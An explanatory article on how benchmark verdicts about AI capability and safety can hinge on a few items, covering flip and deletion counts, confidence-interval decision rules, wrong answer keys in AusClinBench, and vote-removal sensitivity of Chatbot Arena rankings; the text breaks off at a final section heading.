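# How much capability and safety conclusions depend on individual benchmark items

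## From item results to a verdict

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. The results are used to support important conclusions, such as that a new model is still below the level its developer treats as dangerous, that one model is better than another, or that models are improving at a certain pace. Every such conclusion is calculated from results on individual questions. It often depends on hundreds of them, but sometimes a handful decide it, and then one wrong answer key or one odd choice of question can reverse it.

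### Items, scores and verdicts

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, marked separately from the others. Some people call it a "sample" or an "example", according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). That guide for outside evaluators comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. A trial is a single attempt at an item, and evaluators often run several trials per item. A split is a named part of a benchmark, such as its public tasks, one subject or one difficulty band. GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, has chemistry, physics and biology splits.

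An evaluation first produces a table with a row for each item and a column for each model. Each cell holds a mark, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a fraction if the model had several trials. These marks depend on how the evaluator selects items, formats prompts, queries the model and scores its answers. A harness (the software and settings that present items to a model and score its answers) carries out those choices. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, rescored one model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changing only the filter that extracts the final answer from the text. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. This was a small exploratory test on one model and one task, but it shows that a single scoring choice can change many marks at once.

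The usual score is the average of a model's column. More generally, if x₁, x₂ and so on are the marks and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights of the items,

score = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

and the plain average is the case in which all weights are equal. Plain averaging therefore treats every question as equally informative, as Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, point out. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, instead estimates a hidden level of ability. In its simplest version the probability that a model answers item i correctly is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − bᵢ)), where θ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of an item has an even chance of solving it.

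A verdict is the conclusion someone draws from item results, and a decision rule is the stated procedure for drawing it. The textbook chapter *Validity* gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. If the rule sets the threshold at 85%, or 425 questions, the verdict is that the model has reached it, with five questions to spare. A threshold verdict has two possible values, reached or not reached. A ranking depends on the differences between models, so an item that all of them solve doesn't affect it. An estimated level, such as the ability θ above, is a position on a scale, and it can shift slightly without anyone calling it a different verdict unless the rule says how much movement counts.

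A verdict about change over time can mix the effects of new models with those of new items. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, compared 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. The later group scored markedly higher even though its test was harder. An analyst cannot tell from the totals how much of the rise comes from real improvement, how much from items that have become too easy to separate models, and how much from test questions that leaked into training data.

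Many published verdicts have no decision rule. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed language model, a smaller copy that is cheaper to run, performs as well as the original. None stated in advance how large a difference would still count as performing as well. Without such a margin, nobody can work out which changes to the items would overturn the claim.

### One item that decides

In the invented table below, two models attempt five multiple-choice items. Under the decision rule, the model with more right answers leads, and equal scores are a tie.

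| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Model A leads by 20 percentage points and would still lead if an analyst removed any single item other than item 3. Without item 3, each model has two right answers out of four, so they tie. Item 3 is therefore a pivotal item, which is one whose removal or changed result, alone or as part of a small set, changes the verdict.

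An analyst can test the effect of removing an item, changing its result, or changing its weight. Removal covers the case where the benchmark's makers should have left the item out, perhaps because the question is ambiguous or out of date, or because it tests something other than what the benchmark claims to measure.

Changing a result represents a mistake in the marking, most often a wrong answer key. Suppose the key to item 3 is wrong. Model A loses its mark, and if B gave the correct answer, B gains one. B then leads 3 to 2, a reversal that removing an item could not produce. A wrong key to item 1 or 2 would cost both models a mark and leave A in front. On items 4 and 5, which both models failed, a corrected key would produce a tie only if B had given the right answer and A had not. If a grader instead misread a single answer, correcting it would level the scores whenever it took a mark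 from A or gave one to B, which is possible on any of the five items. The list of pivotal items therefore depends on the change being tested, and an analyst who reports such a list has to say which change it was.

Scores also change with wording, even when nobody has made a mistake. In a 2025 study, Jo and Wilson reworded the questions in eight tasks and gave them to seven open models. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the average over rewordings, by as much as 15 percentage points in either direction. These models were small, but the same test also showed bias in GPT-4.1, a much stronger model at the time.

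Changing the weights of items changes the mix of tasks that a score represents. A benchmark with 200 chemistry questions and 50 biology questions counts chemistry four times as heavily in its plain average, and a user who cares mainly about biology may want other proportions. In the five-item table, halving the weight of item 3 cuts A's lead from 20 points to 11. No set of positive weights would erase the lead, because B doesn't beat A on any item. If B had also solved item 4, the models would be tied at three items each under equal weights, and under unequal weights the model that solved the more heavily weighted of items 3 and 4 would lead.

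A reader can check a table of five rows by eye. For a long table of right and wrong marks, a short formula gives the number of results that would have to change to alter the verdict. When a fitted model produces the score, as in item response theory, analysts use influence scores, which estimate how much one data point changes the result.

### Sampling error and the confidence interval

A benchmark contains a few of the many similar items its makers could have written. Sampling error is the difference between a model's score on those few items and the score it would get on all of them. Nobody can observe this difference directly, but researchers can estimate its likely size from the number of items in the benchmark and how much the scores vary from item to item.

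The model with 430 right answers out of 500 scores 86%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is the standard deviation of the marks divided by the square root of the number of items, or about 1.6 percentage points here. Going roughly two standard errors to each side gives a 95% confidence interval from 83% to 89%. If evaluators repeated the exercise many times with fresh items, about 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true score. The 85% threshold lies inside this interval, so the same model could well score below it on a fresh set of 500 similar questions. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many items.

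The interval's width should depend on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance across the broader universe of similar questions). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions were included. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. In the five-item table, if each model gives the same answers every time, A's lead on those five items is certain, but it provides almost no evidence about which model would do better on a sixth.

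The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report standard errors or intervals with their results. Jo and Wilson found that most evaluations gave only a score. Even a correct, narrow interval does not show that the benchmark measures the right thing. *Validity* describes a coding test whose items come from a popular tutorial site. The top models have memorised the solutions, and the scores are perfectly stable.

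An interval also gives the size of the uncertainty without identifying the items behind it. When answers are marked right or wrong, the interval depends only on the total score and the number of items, so it would be the same whichever 430 of the 500 questions the model got right. It therefore can't show whether the five questions that keep the model above the threshold are flawless or all have wrong answer keys.

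Comparisons between models have the same limitation. Singh tested two methods of compressing the same model on 1,000 GSM8K items, with five runs each. The averages were 74.28% and 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points, with a 95% interval from 2.24 points in favour of one method to 1.34 points in favour of the other. Only the first method was right on 9.12% of items, and only the second on 8.54%. The two methods therefore differed on about 177 items in every thousand, but nearly all of these differences cancelled out in the averages, and the interval does not show which items these were. Singh chose this case for its clarity, and it is the most extreme of the eight in the experiment.

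In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full publication behind NIST's summary, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use richer statistics to estimate each item's difficulty. But a difficult item isn't necessarily pivotal. Removing either of the two hardest items in the table, 4 or 5, doesn't change the verdict.

### Why the analysis needs item-level results

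Readers cannot tell from total scores which items are pivotal, or even how many are. Suppose a report gives only the scores from the five-item table, 60% for A and 40% for B. Those scores are possible whether the models both solved two of the same items, one, or none. If they have two in common, removing one particular item would eliminate A's lead. If they have one in common, removing either of two items would do so, and if they have none, removing any one of three would.

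Real data show the same thing on a larger scale. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original from public records of item results. The two models had the same total score in 145 of them, but got different items right in 128 of those.

Jiang and colleagues argue that AI evaluators should release item-level data by default. They say such data are "rarely shared and analyzed" and that evaluators routinely discard them once they have the totals, but they do not count how often this happens. Singh audited 16 claims about compressed models and found that none came with item results for the tasks it rested on. Three came with item results only for other tasks, and five reported too little for any numerical check. The audit is a single-author preprint, and Singh does not estimate how common the problem is in the wider literature. Singh does not call any of the claims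 false, only impossible for a reader to check.

There are enough item-level data for Singh to have assembled 1,707 comparisons. Several large public leaderboards release some of their item-level data, in differing formats. Jiang and colleagues have gathered part of these data into OpenEval, an archive of about 10 million responses to 155,000 items. But there is a shortage of item results attached to the particular claims that readers want to examine.

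Archives of this sort can also expose suspect items. Jiang and colleagues calculated how strongly success on each of 567 MMLU items correlated with success on the rest of the test. On some items, models that were stronger overall did worse than weaker ones, which can mean that the answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous.

The main objection to release is contamination. Once questions and answers are public, developers may train on them, by accident or on purpose, and the benchmark then no longer measures what it was meant to. Some researchers have therefore urged benchmark makers to stop posting test data in plain text. Jiang and colleagues reply that openness helps outsiders detect contamination, and they propose safeguards such as withholding some items, restricting access to registered researchers, or releasing items after a delay. They concede that nobody has yet established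 how well these safeguards work in practice.

Analysts can find pivotal items from a table of scores listed under anonymous item numbers. Such a table reveals none of the questions, so the objection has less force here than it seems. Judging whether a pivotal item is any good does require reading it, but by then the analyst may need to see only a few items.

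## Counting the items between a score and its threshold

When a benchmark uses plain accuracy and a fixed threshold, a reader can calculate how many items separate a model from the opposite verdict using only the total score and the number of items. The flip count is the smallest number of item results that must change to reverse the verdict, and the deletion count is the smallest number of items an analyst must remove to reverse it. Comparing two models this way requires results for each item. Medical researchers use a similar measure, the fragility index, which is the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a trial's result to lose statistical significance.

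### Stating the decision rule exactly

The counts depend on details of the decision rule that are easy to leave vague. Suppose a model has 430 right answers out of 500, and the threshold is 85%, or 425 answers. If the rule is "at least 85%", the model fails once six of its right answers turn out to be wrong. If the rule is "more than 85%", it fails after five. If the evaluators round the score to a whole percentage before applying the "at least" rule, 423 right answers still pass as 85%, so the model fails only after eight.

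The rule also has to specify which items count. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on questions about Australian clinical rules and left out replies that the scoring software could not read. Counting two such replies as wrong answers would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%. Either choice is defensible, but they give different totals and therefore different counts of the items between the score and its threshold.

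A larger difference is whether the rule applies to the score or to its confidence interval. *READY or Not* (2026), which sets out a way to decide when an organisation can deploy an AI agent, reports both an estimated overall success rate and a 95% lower bound, which the true rate probably exceeds. These figures come from a medical test of 375 cases, in which the agent handles some cases itself and the rest go to review. If the required level is between the estimate and the lower bound, an agent would pass a rule about the score but fail a rule about the bound. Even the bound leaves out some uncertainty, because the reviewers' success rate is an assumption.

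### Formulas for the two counts

Suppose a model answers k of n items correctly and passes if k/n is at least t, the threshold written as a fraction. It then needs at least tn correct answers to pass.

If the model has passed and an analyst changes f of its right answers to wrong, it has k − f right answers left and fails once k − f is less than tn. The flip count is therefore the smallest whole number greater than k − tn. Deleting a solved item lowers both the number of right answers and the number of items, so after d deletions the score is (k − d)/(n − d), which falls below t once d is greater than (k − tn)/(1 − t).

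If a model answers k of n items correctly and falls short of the threshold t, it needs another tn − k right answers, rounded up, to pass. Deleting d of the items it got wrong raises its score to k/(n − d), which reaches t once d is at least n − k/t.

| Current verdict | Flip count | Deletion count |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached | first whole number above k − tn | first whole number above (k − tn)/(1 − t) |
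| Threshold not reached | tn − k, rounded up | n − k/t, rounded up |

For example, if a test has 40 items and a threshold of 50%, a model needs 20 right answers to pass. A model with 18 fails. It would pass if two of its wrong answers became right, or if an analyst deleted four items it got wrong, leaving 18 out of 36. A model with 22 passes. It would fail if three of its right answers became wrong, or if an analyst deleted five items it got right, leaving 17 out of 35. Both models are two answers from the threshold, but reversing the pass takes one more changed answer or deleted item because a score of exactly 50% counts as a pass.

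At a threshold of 50%, one flip has the same effect as two deletions, but the ratio changes with the threshold. Deleting a solved item removes one right answer but also lowers the number the model needs by the threshold t, so at a high threshold the two effects nearly cancel. The model with 430 right answers out of 500 would fail an 85% threshold after 6 flips, but only after 34 deletions of solved items. An analyst who tested only deletions could therefore conclude that its pass was secure, even though 6 wrong answer keys would overturn it. A model with 420 right answers fails, but would pass after 5 flips or 6 deletions of items it missed.

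The pattern reverses at a low threshold, which developers may use in tests of dangerous abilities. A model that solves 8 of 100 tasks is below a 10% threshold. Solving two more of the 100 tasks would bring it to 10%, but an analyst would have to delete 20 failed tasks to get the same score.

Both counts assume that every change moves the score in the same direction. A review of answer keys will often find some mistakes that helped the model and others that hurt it, and these partly cancel out. A flip count of six therefore means that changing the verdict takes at least six corrections, but not every set of six would change it.

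### Why the count does not identify the items

Under plain accuracy, every solved item adds the same amount to the score. When a model passes with 22 out of 40, getting any three of those 22 items wrong instead would turn the pass into a fail, and there are 1,540 ways to choose three. All 22 items are pivotal, because each belongs to some of these sets. The formula therefore gives the number of items that decide the verdict but doesn't help identify them.

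Unequal weights narrow the choice of items somewhat, because an analyst looking for the smallest set of flips starts with the most heavily weighted solved items and works down. If the weights are equal, the analyst needs evidence beyond the total score that some results are less reliable than others.

Repeating a test is one source of such evidence. If a model solves an item on one attempt and fails it on the next, its mark for that item partly reflects chance. The grader can vary as well, especially when it is another language model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a test in which an AI judge made the same comparisons ten times. For Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, there were 5,000 comparisons, covering 500 prompts for each of ten models. Any change in the judge's decision counted as instability, including a change from a win to a tie. Applied to a single benchmark,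 the same procedure produces a list of items whose marks might change if they were graded again.

An AI judge's marks can vary a lot when it grades the same answers more than once. *HealthCraft* (2026), a set of about 200 simulated tasks in emergency medicine, breaks each task into marking criteria. When an AI judge marked 100 of these criteria three times each, its marks agreed 77.0% of the time. A criterion is only part of an item, so this figure doesn't directly show how often whole items would flip between pass and fail. But with marking this inconsistent, a verdict that depends on two or three marks could easily change if the judge graded the same answers again.

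Repeating the test cannot reveal a wrong answer key, because a wrong key gives the same wrong mark every time. To find one, someone usually has to read the question and check the key against its source.

### Rules that test the whole interval

To try to keep a few items from deciding the verdict, some evaluators apply the threshold to a confidence interval around the score. The model passes if the whole interval is above the threshold and fails if it is all below, and the result is undecided if the interval contains the threshold. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) use such a rule for medical decision-support software and call the third outcome "inconclusive".

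The rule needs a formula for the interval. The simplest is the Wald interval, which is the observed score p = k/n plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, as in the earlier example of 430 right answers. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) explains why it works badly when there are few items or the score is close to 0% or 100%. The interval can extend below 0% or above 100%. If a model solves none of the items, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that a few failures prove the model can never succeed.

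The Wilson interval avoids these problems. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between the two values of

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The standard error measures how much scores would vary from one set of n items to another. The Wilson interval contains every possible true success rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated separately for each rate. The Wald interval uses one standard error, calculated from the observed score, for every rate.

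This makes it easy to check whether a threshold t is inside a Wilson interval. It is inside whenever k differs from tn by no more than z√(nt(1 − t)). A rule that tests the interval therefore works like two ordinary thresholds:

- the model fails if k is below tn − z√(nt(1 − t));
- the model passes if k is above tn + z√(nt(1 − t));
- the result is undecided if k is anywhere between.

In the example with 40 items and a threshold of 50%, the cut-offs are 13.8 and 26.2 right answers. A model fails with 13 or fewer, passes with 27 or more, and is undecided from 14 to 26. When the rule tested only the score, the model with 18 right answers failed and the model with 22 passed. Both are now undecided, and the model with 18 would need nine more right answers to pass, instead of two.

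The interval rule makes turning a fail into a pass much harder, requiring at least 14 flips in this example. But a single item can still change the verdict at either cut-off. A model with 13 right answers fails, while a model with 14 is undecided. If "fail" and "undecided" lead to different decisions, that one item matters as much as an item at an ordinary threshold.

### AusClinBench and its two wrong keys

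AusClinBench shows how this can happen. Epstein, an Australian general practitioner, published the version discussed here as a preprint in October 2026. It contains 142 questions about matters such as which medicines the government subsidises, what doctors may bill for, and when children should be vaccinated. Each question is a short clinical scenario with one correct answer, and software gives a mark only if the model's answer matches the key exactly. The main score excludes five questions about points on which the official guideline gives no direction, which leaves 137 scored items.

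Before running any model, Epstein wrote down a rule for deciding whether the leading model "fails" or "clears" Australian clinical policy. The rule compares the model's 95% Wilson interval with a threshold, originally 90%, and its stated aim is to prevent one item from deciding the outcome. If the interval crosses the threshold, more items are needed. In the first run, in July 2026, the leading model's whole interval was below the threshold, so the verdict was that models failed. Newer models then scored higher, and that verdict no longer stands.

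By October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro led the benchmark, and the threshold was 95%. The model had 126 right answers in version 1.4. Epstein then found that one answer key was wrong. The question asks how long an Aboriginal teenager should continue preventive treatment after one episode of acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. The key was ten years or until the age of 21, based on a 2017 review. The Australian guideline had changed in 2020 to at least five years or until the age of 21, whichever is longer. Nineteen of the 28 models had given the current answer and received no mark, while eight had given the old answer and received one. Correcting the key raised GPT-6 Astra Pro's total to 127.

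The table gives the Wilson interval for several possible scores. It follows from the formula above with n = 137.

| Right answers | Score | 95% Wilson interval | Verdict at a 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 91.2% | 85.3% to 94.9% | models fail |
| 126 | 92.0% | 86.2% to 95.5% | undecided |
| 127 | 92.7% | 87.1% to 96.0% | undecided |
| 135 | 98.5% | 94.8% to 99.6% | undecided |
| 136 | 99.3% | 96.0% to 99.9% | models pass |

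With 127 right answers, the verdict is undecided. If one of those answers matched a wrong key, the model's score would drop to 126 and the verdict would stay the same. If two did, the score would drop to 125 and the verdict would become "models fail". Before Epstein corrected the rheumatic fever key, the score was 126, so a single further wrong key could have decided the verdict, which the rule was meant to prevent.

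The opposite verdict is much further away. For models to pass, the leader would need 136 right answers, nine more than it has. If the rule had tested only the score, the leader would have failed by four right answers, because 95% of 137 is just over 130. Testing the interval produced a more cautious verdict with a smaller flip count.

The deletion count is quite different. An analyst would have to remove 27 of the leader's solved items to change the verdict to "models fail". The current verdict therefore looks secure if the concern is that some questions do not belong in the benchmark, but not if the concern is that the answer keys are wrong.

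The choice of interval also affects the count. The number of wrong keys among the leader's right answers needed to reach "models fail" is two under the Wilson formula, three under Clopper–Pearson and four under Wald. Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary because their coverage never falls below 95%, and *HealthCraft* gives that extra width as a reason for preferring Wilson intervals in a benchmark of about 200 items. None of these formulas is a mistake, so an evaluator who wants the verdict to be credible has to choose one before seeing the results, as Epstein did.

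Two wrong keys would change the verdict only if correcting them took GPT-6 Astra Pro down to 125 and also lowered the score of GPT-6 Astra, a closely related model, by at least one mark overall. The rule applies to whichever model is in the lead, and GPT-6 Astra has 126 right answers. If it stayed at 126, it would become the leader and the verdict would remain undecided. The corrections would probably lower both scores, because the totals imply that the two models solved at least 116 of the same items.

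### How much weight the AusClinBench verdict can bear

Epstein raised the threshold from 90% to 95% on 7 September 2026, after seeing results that included GPT-6 Astra Pro's. Epstein gave a clinical reason, that an error rate of one in ten seemed too high for rules that determine a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. Epstein calls the new figure a personal judgement and acknowledges that the change made "models fail" easier to reach and "models pass" harder. Epstein also discloses in the preprint that a "models fail" verdict would keep the project going, and that a consultancy Epstein runs could benefit from the benchmark's visibility.

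Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% left the result undecided, because the leader's interval contains both values. But the result was closer to a pass at 90% and is closer to a fail at 95%. With a threshold of 90%, the result is undecided if the leader gets 117 to 130 answers right. Models would pass if the leader got four more answers right, and fail if it got eleven fewer. With a threshold of 95%, models would pass with nine more right answers and fail with two fewer.

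Epstein wrote all the keys alone. Two other general practitioners are due to review them but had not done so when the preprint came out. An automated check revisits each source and confirms that the quoted sentence is still there. It missed the rheumatic fever error because it cannot detect that a newer guideline has replaced an article whose text is unchanged. Epstein had also corrected an earlier wrong key from July. Both corrections favoured the models overall.

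It is hard to estimate how likely two more wrong keys are to count against the leader. A correction lowers a model's score only if the model made the same mistake as the key. A model that knows the rules well will more often disagree with a wrong key, as GPT-6 Astra Pro did on rheumatic fever, and will gain a mark when the key is corrected. Any further wrong keys are therefore more likely to be among the model's ten wrong answers than that small number suggests. But models do sometimes share mistakes. Eight gave the outdated answer on rheumatic fever, and on a billing question eight of nine gave the same answer, which contradicted the official source. Agreement between a model and the key, or among several models, therefore can't replace checking the source. Audits of other benchmarks have also found wrong keys, so the problem isn't limited to tests with a single author.

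Exact matching caused other errors. In an early version, some models lost marks for giving the right answer in different words, such as "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb". Epstein converted eleven such questions to a fixed list of options. After the main round of conversions, which covered nine of them, every model's score rose by between 0.3 and 4.8 points. Part of the rise may be because recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing one. On 137 items, a rise of 4.8 points is between six and seven right answers, several times the two answers that separate the leading model from the threshold for "models fail". Twenty-four questions still have at least one free-text field.

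Variation between runs of the same model could also change the verdict. In July, Epstein ran one model twice under identical conditions, and 8 of its 284 results changed. If GPT-6 Astra Pro varied at the same rate, about four of its 137 results would differ between runs, although gains and losses could cancel out. This estimate is rough at best, because it comes from a single repeat of one model under an earlier version of the scoring. The Wilson intervals do not include this variation.

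Two other features of the rule make a wrong verdict more likely. The leader is the highest scorer of 28 models, and the highest of many imprecise scores is more likely than the others to have benefited from luck. The rule also sets no maximum number of items. If an evaluator keeps adding items and checking the result, the chance of a false "pass" or "fail" rises above the 5% that a 95% interval suggests.

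Epstein estimates that if the leader kept scoring 92.7%, it would take about 350 questions for its whole interval to fall below 95%. Before the rheumatic fever correction, the estimate was about 205, so correcting one answer key raised the required number of questions by roughly 145. Adding questions would narrow the interval but would not correct the existing keys. Marking any two of the leader's 127 right answers wrong would lower its total to 125, and there are 8,001 such pairs. Outsiders cannot check most of these answers, because Epstein keeps 112 of the 142 questions private to stop developers from training on them.

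## Finding the deciding data points when the score comes from a fitted model

Many published scores come from fitting a statistical model to the data instead of averaging marks. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two AI models gave the better answer, ranks the models by fitting a statistical model to the votes. Item response theory fits a model to right and wrong answers, and METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, fits a curve to obtain its time horizons. Each data point moves a fitted score by a different amount, which depends on all the other data, so the counting formulas for plain accuracy don't apply. Analysts instead estimate how far the result would move without each data point, remove the points with the largest effect, and refit the model to see whether the conclusion changes.

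### Too many subsets to try

In a ranking based on votes, a win over a strong opponent raises a model's score more than a win over a weak one. Even a vote between two other models can shift the score slightly, because it changes the estimated strength of the model's opponents. The smallest set of votes that reverses the ranking could therefore be any combination of votes.

There are usually too many combinations of data points to test the effect of removing each one. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) developed a shortcut for economists in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. They give the example of a study with 400 data points. There are about a billion ways to remove four of them, and testing every one would take more than 33 years at one second per analysis. One public set of Chatbot Arena data contains 57,477 votes, and testing the removal of every pair would take about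 52 years at the same speed.

Leave-one-out refitting takes much less computation. The analyst removes one data point, refits the model, records the change, and puts the point back before removing the next. With 57,477 votes and one second per fit, this takes 16 hours. It gives the exact effect of removing each point alone, but not the effect of removing several together.

### Influence scores

Broderick, Giordano and Meager's method, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, avoids most of the refitting. It gives every data point a weight of 1, so that removing a point means lowering its weight to 0. It calculates how fast the result changes when each weight changes very slightly, and assumes that this rate stays constant as the weight falls to 0.

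Suppose the model has a single unknown quantity θ. Most common fitting methods choose the value of θ that solves an equation of the form

w₁g₁(θ) + w₂g₂(θ) + … = 0,

where wₙ is the weight of data point n and gₙ(θ) is its pull on the estimate, positive if the point pulls upwards and negative if it pulls downwards. For a plain average, the pull of a mark xₙ is xₙ − θ, and the pulls balance when θ is the average.

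If an analyst raises the weight of point n slightly, the pulls no longer balance, and the estimate has to move until they do. Differentiating the equation with respect to wₙ gives the rate of this movement, which is the point's influence score:

ψₙ = gₙ(θ̂) / H, where H = −[g₁′(θ̂) + g₂′(θ̂) + …].

Here θ̂ is the original estimate and g′ is the rate at which a pull changes with θ. The numerator is the point's pull, and H measures how firmly the whole data set holds the estimate in place. If the model has several unknown quantities, H becomes a matrix and the division becomes multiplication by its inverse. If the verdict depends on a quantity calculated from the estimates, such as the gap between two models' scores, the chain rule converts the influence scores into effects on that quantity.

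Removing point n lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted change in the estimate is −ψₙ. For a set of points, the prediction is minus the sum of their influence scores. This makes it easy to find the predicted worst-case subset, the set of a given size whose removal moves the result furthest towards the opposite verdict. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the model to all the data.
2. Calculate each point's influence score for the quantity that decides the verdict.
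3. Sort the points and select those with the largest effect in the direction of the opposite verdict, until the predicted change is big enough to reverse it.
4. Remove the selected points, fit the model again and check whether the verdict has really changed.

The approximation can be close, as in an invented example where model A wins 55 of 100 votes and model B wins 45. If δ is the gap between their scores and A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^−δ), the fitted gap is ln(55/45), or 0.201. Each vote for A has a pull of 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, and H is 100 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 24.75, so each has an influence score of 0.45/24.75, or about 0.018. Eleven of these scores add up to just under 0.201, so the method predicts that B will take the lead after 12 votes for A are removed. In fact, removing 11 is enough, since it leaves 44 votes for A and 45 for B. The prediction is slightly off because the method ignores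 that, with each removal, the remaining votes for A have a slightly larger effect on the gap.

Broderick and colleagues tested the method on published economic studies, including a trial in Mexico that gave some households better access to small loans and had data on about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was a loss of $4.55 every two weeks, adjusted for local prices, which was not statistically significant. The influence scores predicted that removing one particular household would turn the loss into a gain of $0.40, and refitting without that household gave the same figure. Removing 15 households produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03. Other results they tested were much less sensitive, and some held after 5% or even 10% of the data was removed.

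They also showed that the largest change the method can predict is the product of two numbers, which they call noise and shape. The noise is the number of data points multiplied by the typical size (the root mean square) of their influence scores. The shape depends on how concentrated the influence is in a few points, and it cannot exceed √(α(1 − α)) when a fraction α of the data is removed. For 1% of the data, this limit is about 0.1. So if reversing a verdict requires a change of more than a tenth of the noise, the method will predict that removing 1% of the data cannot reverse it. Unlike a standard error, the noise does not shrink as the data set grows, so collecting more data does not by itself make a verdict less sensitive.

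### From votes to a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads the answers of two models and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches, turns these votes into a score for each model. If models i and j have scores θᵢ and θⱼ, the probability that i wins is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

This is the simplest formula of item response theory, with the opponent's score in place of the item's difficulty. Fitting chooses the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so the site fixes one model's score and measures the others against it. To handle ties, it counts each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss.

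The pull of a vote is the difference between the actual result and the predicted probability. If a model has a 95% chance of winning and wins, the vote pulls its score up by 0.05. If it loses, the vote pulls its score down by 0.95, which is 19 times as much, so a few surprising losses can cancel out many expected wins.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to such rankings in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Their program tests whether removing a small fraction of votes can change which models are in the top k places. It checks pairs of models, one inside the top k and one outside, starting with the pair whose scores are closest. For each pair, it calculates how every vote influences the gap between their scores, including votes that involve neither model. It then removes the most influential votes, refits the Bradley–Terry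 model and stops as soon as a pair changes places. With about 50,000 votes, this takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

The study used public data from Chatbot Arena and from three similar sites for images, web search and web development. It also used MT-bench, a set of 80 written questions on which judges compare the answers of six models, and two sports data sets for comparison. Chatbot Arena and MT-bench had separate sets of votes by humans and by AI judges.

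| Data | Judge | Total votes or matches | Removed to change the leader | Share of total | Removed to change the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | human | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| NBA basketball | none | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% | not tested |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | human | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | human | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
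| Search Arena | human | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | unclear |
| ATP tennis | none | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | not tested |
| MT-bench | human | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

The last column refers to a more cautious ranking that Chatbot Arena also publishes, in which one model ranks above another only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. Several models can therefore share first place. The column gives the number of votes whose removal adds a model to this group or takes one out. For MT-bench with AI judges, the paper reports this number as both 40 votes and 4.00% of the total, but the two figures do not match.

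Lower places on Chatbot Arena were just as sensitive. Removing three human votes changed which models were in the top five, and removing one was enough to change the top ten or the top twenty. Changing the top three required removing 29. Every removed vote involved at least one of the two models that changed places.

Random removal had much less effect. Huang, Shen and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes from each data set, 100 times. The leader never changed except in Chatbot Arena with human votes, where it changed in 23 of the 100 trials. The reversal with two votes therefore depends on choosing exactly the right ones.

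### Why some rankings are more sensitive

A narrow gap at the top explains much of the difference. When Huang, Shen and colleagues left out every vote involving Chatbot Arena's second-placed model, it took 38 further removals to change the leader. It took 63 when they left out the models in second to fifth place. That is only 0.1% of the votes, so the lead over lower-ranked models also depended on very few of them.

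Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was less sensitive because it has carefully written questions and expert judges, most of them graduate students. But they did not separate this from the effect of the gap between the models, and MT-bench compares only six models. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because MT-bench with AI judges was also much less sensitive than any of the arenas. Rankings can also be sensitive without poor judging. Basketball scores don't depend on voters, yet 17 of 109,892 games decided which team came first.

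The comparison between human and AI judges was inconclusive. On MT-bench, the ranking from AI votes was more sensitive. On Chatbot Arena, the ranking from human votes was more sensitive for most places, but not for the top three.

### The two votes

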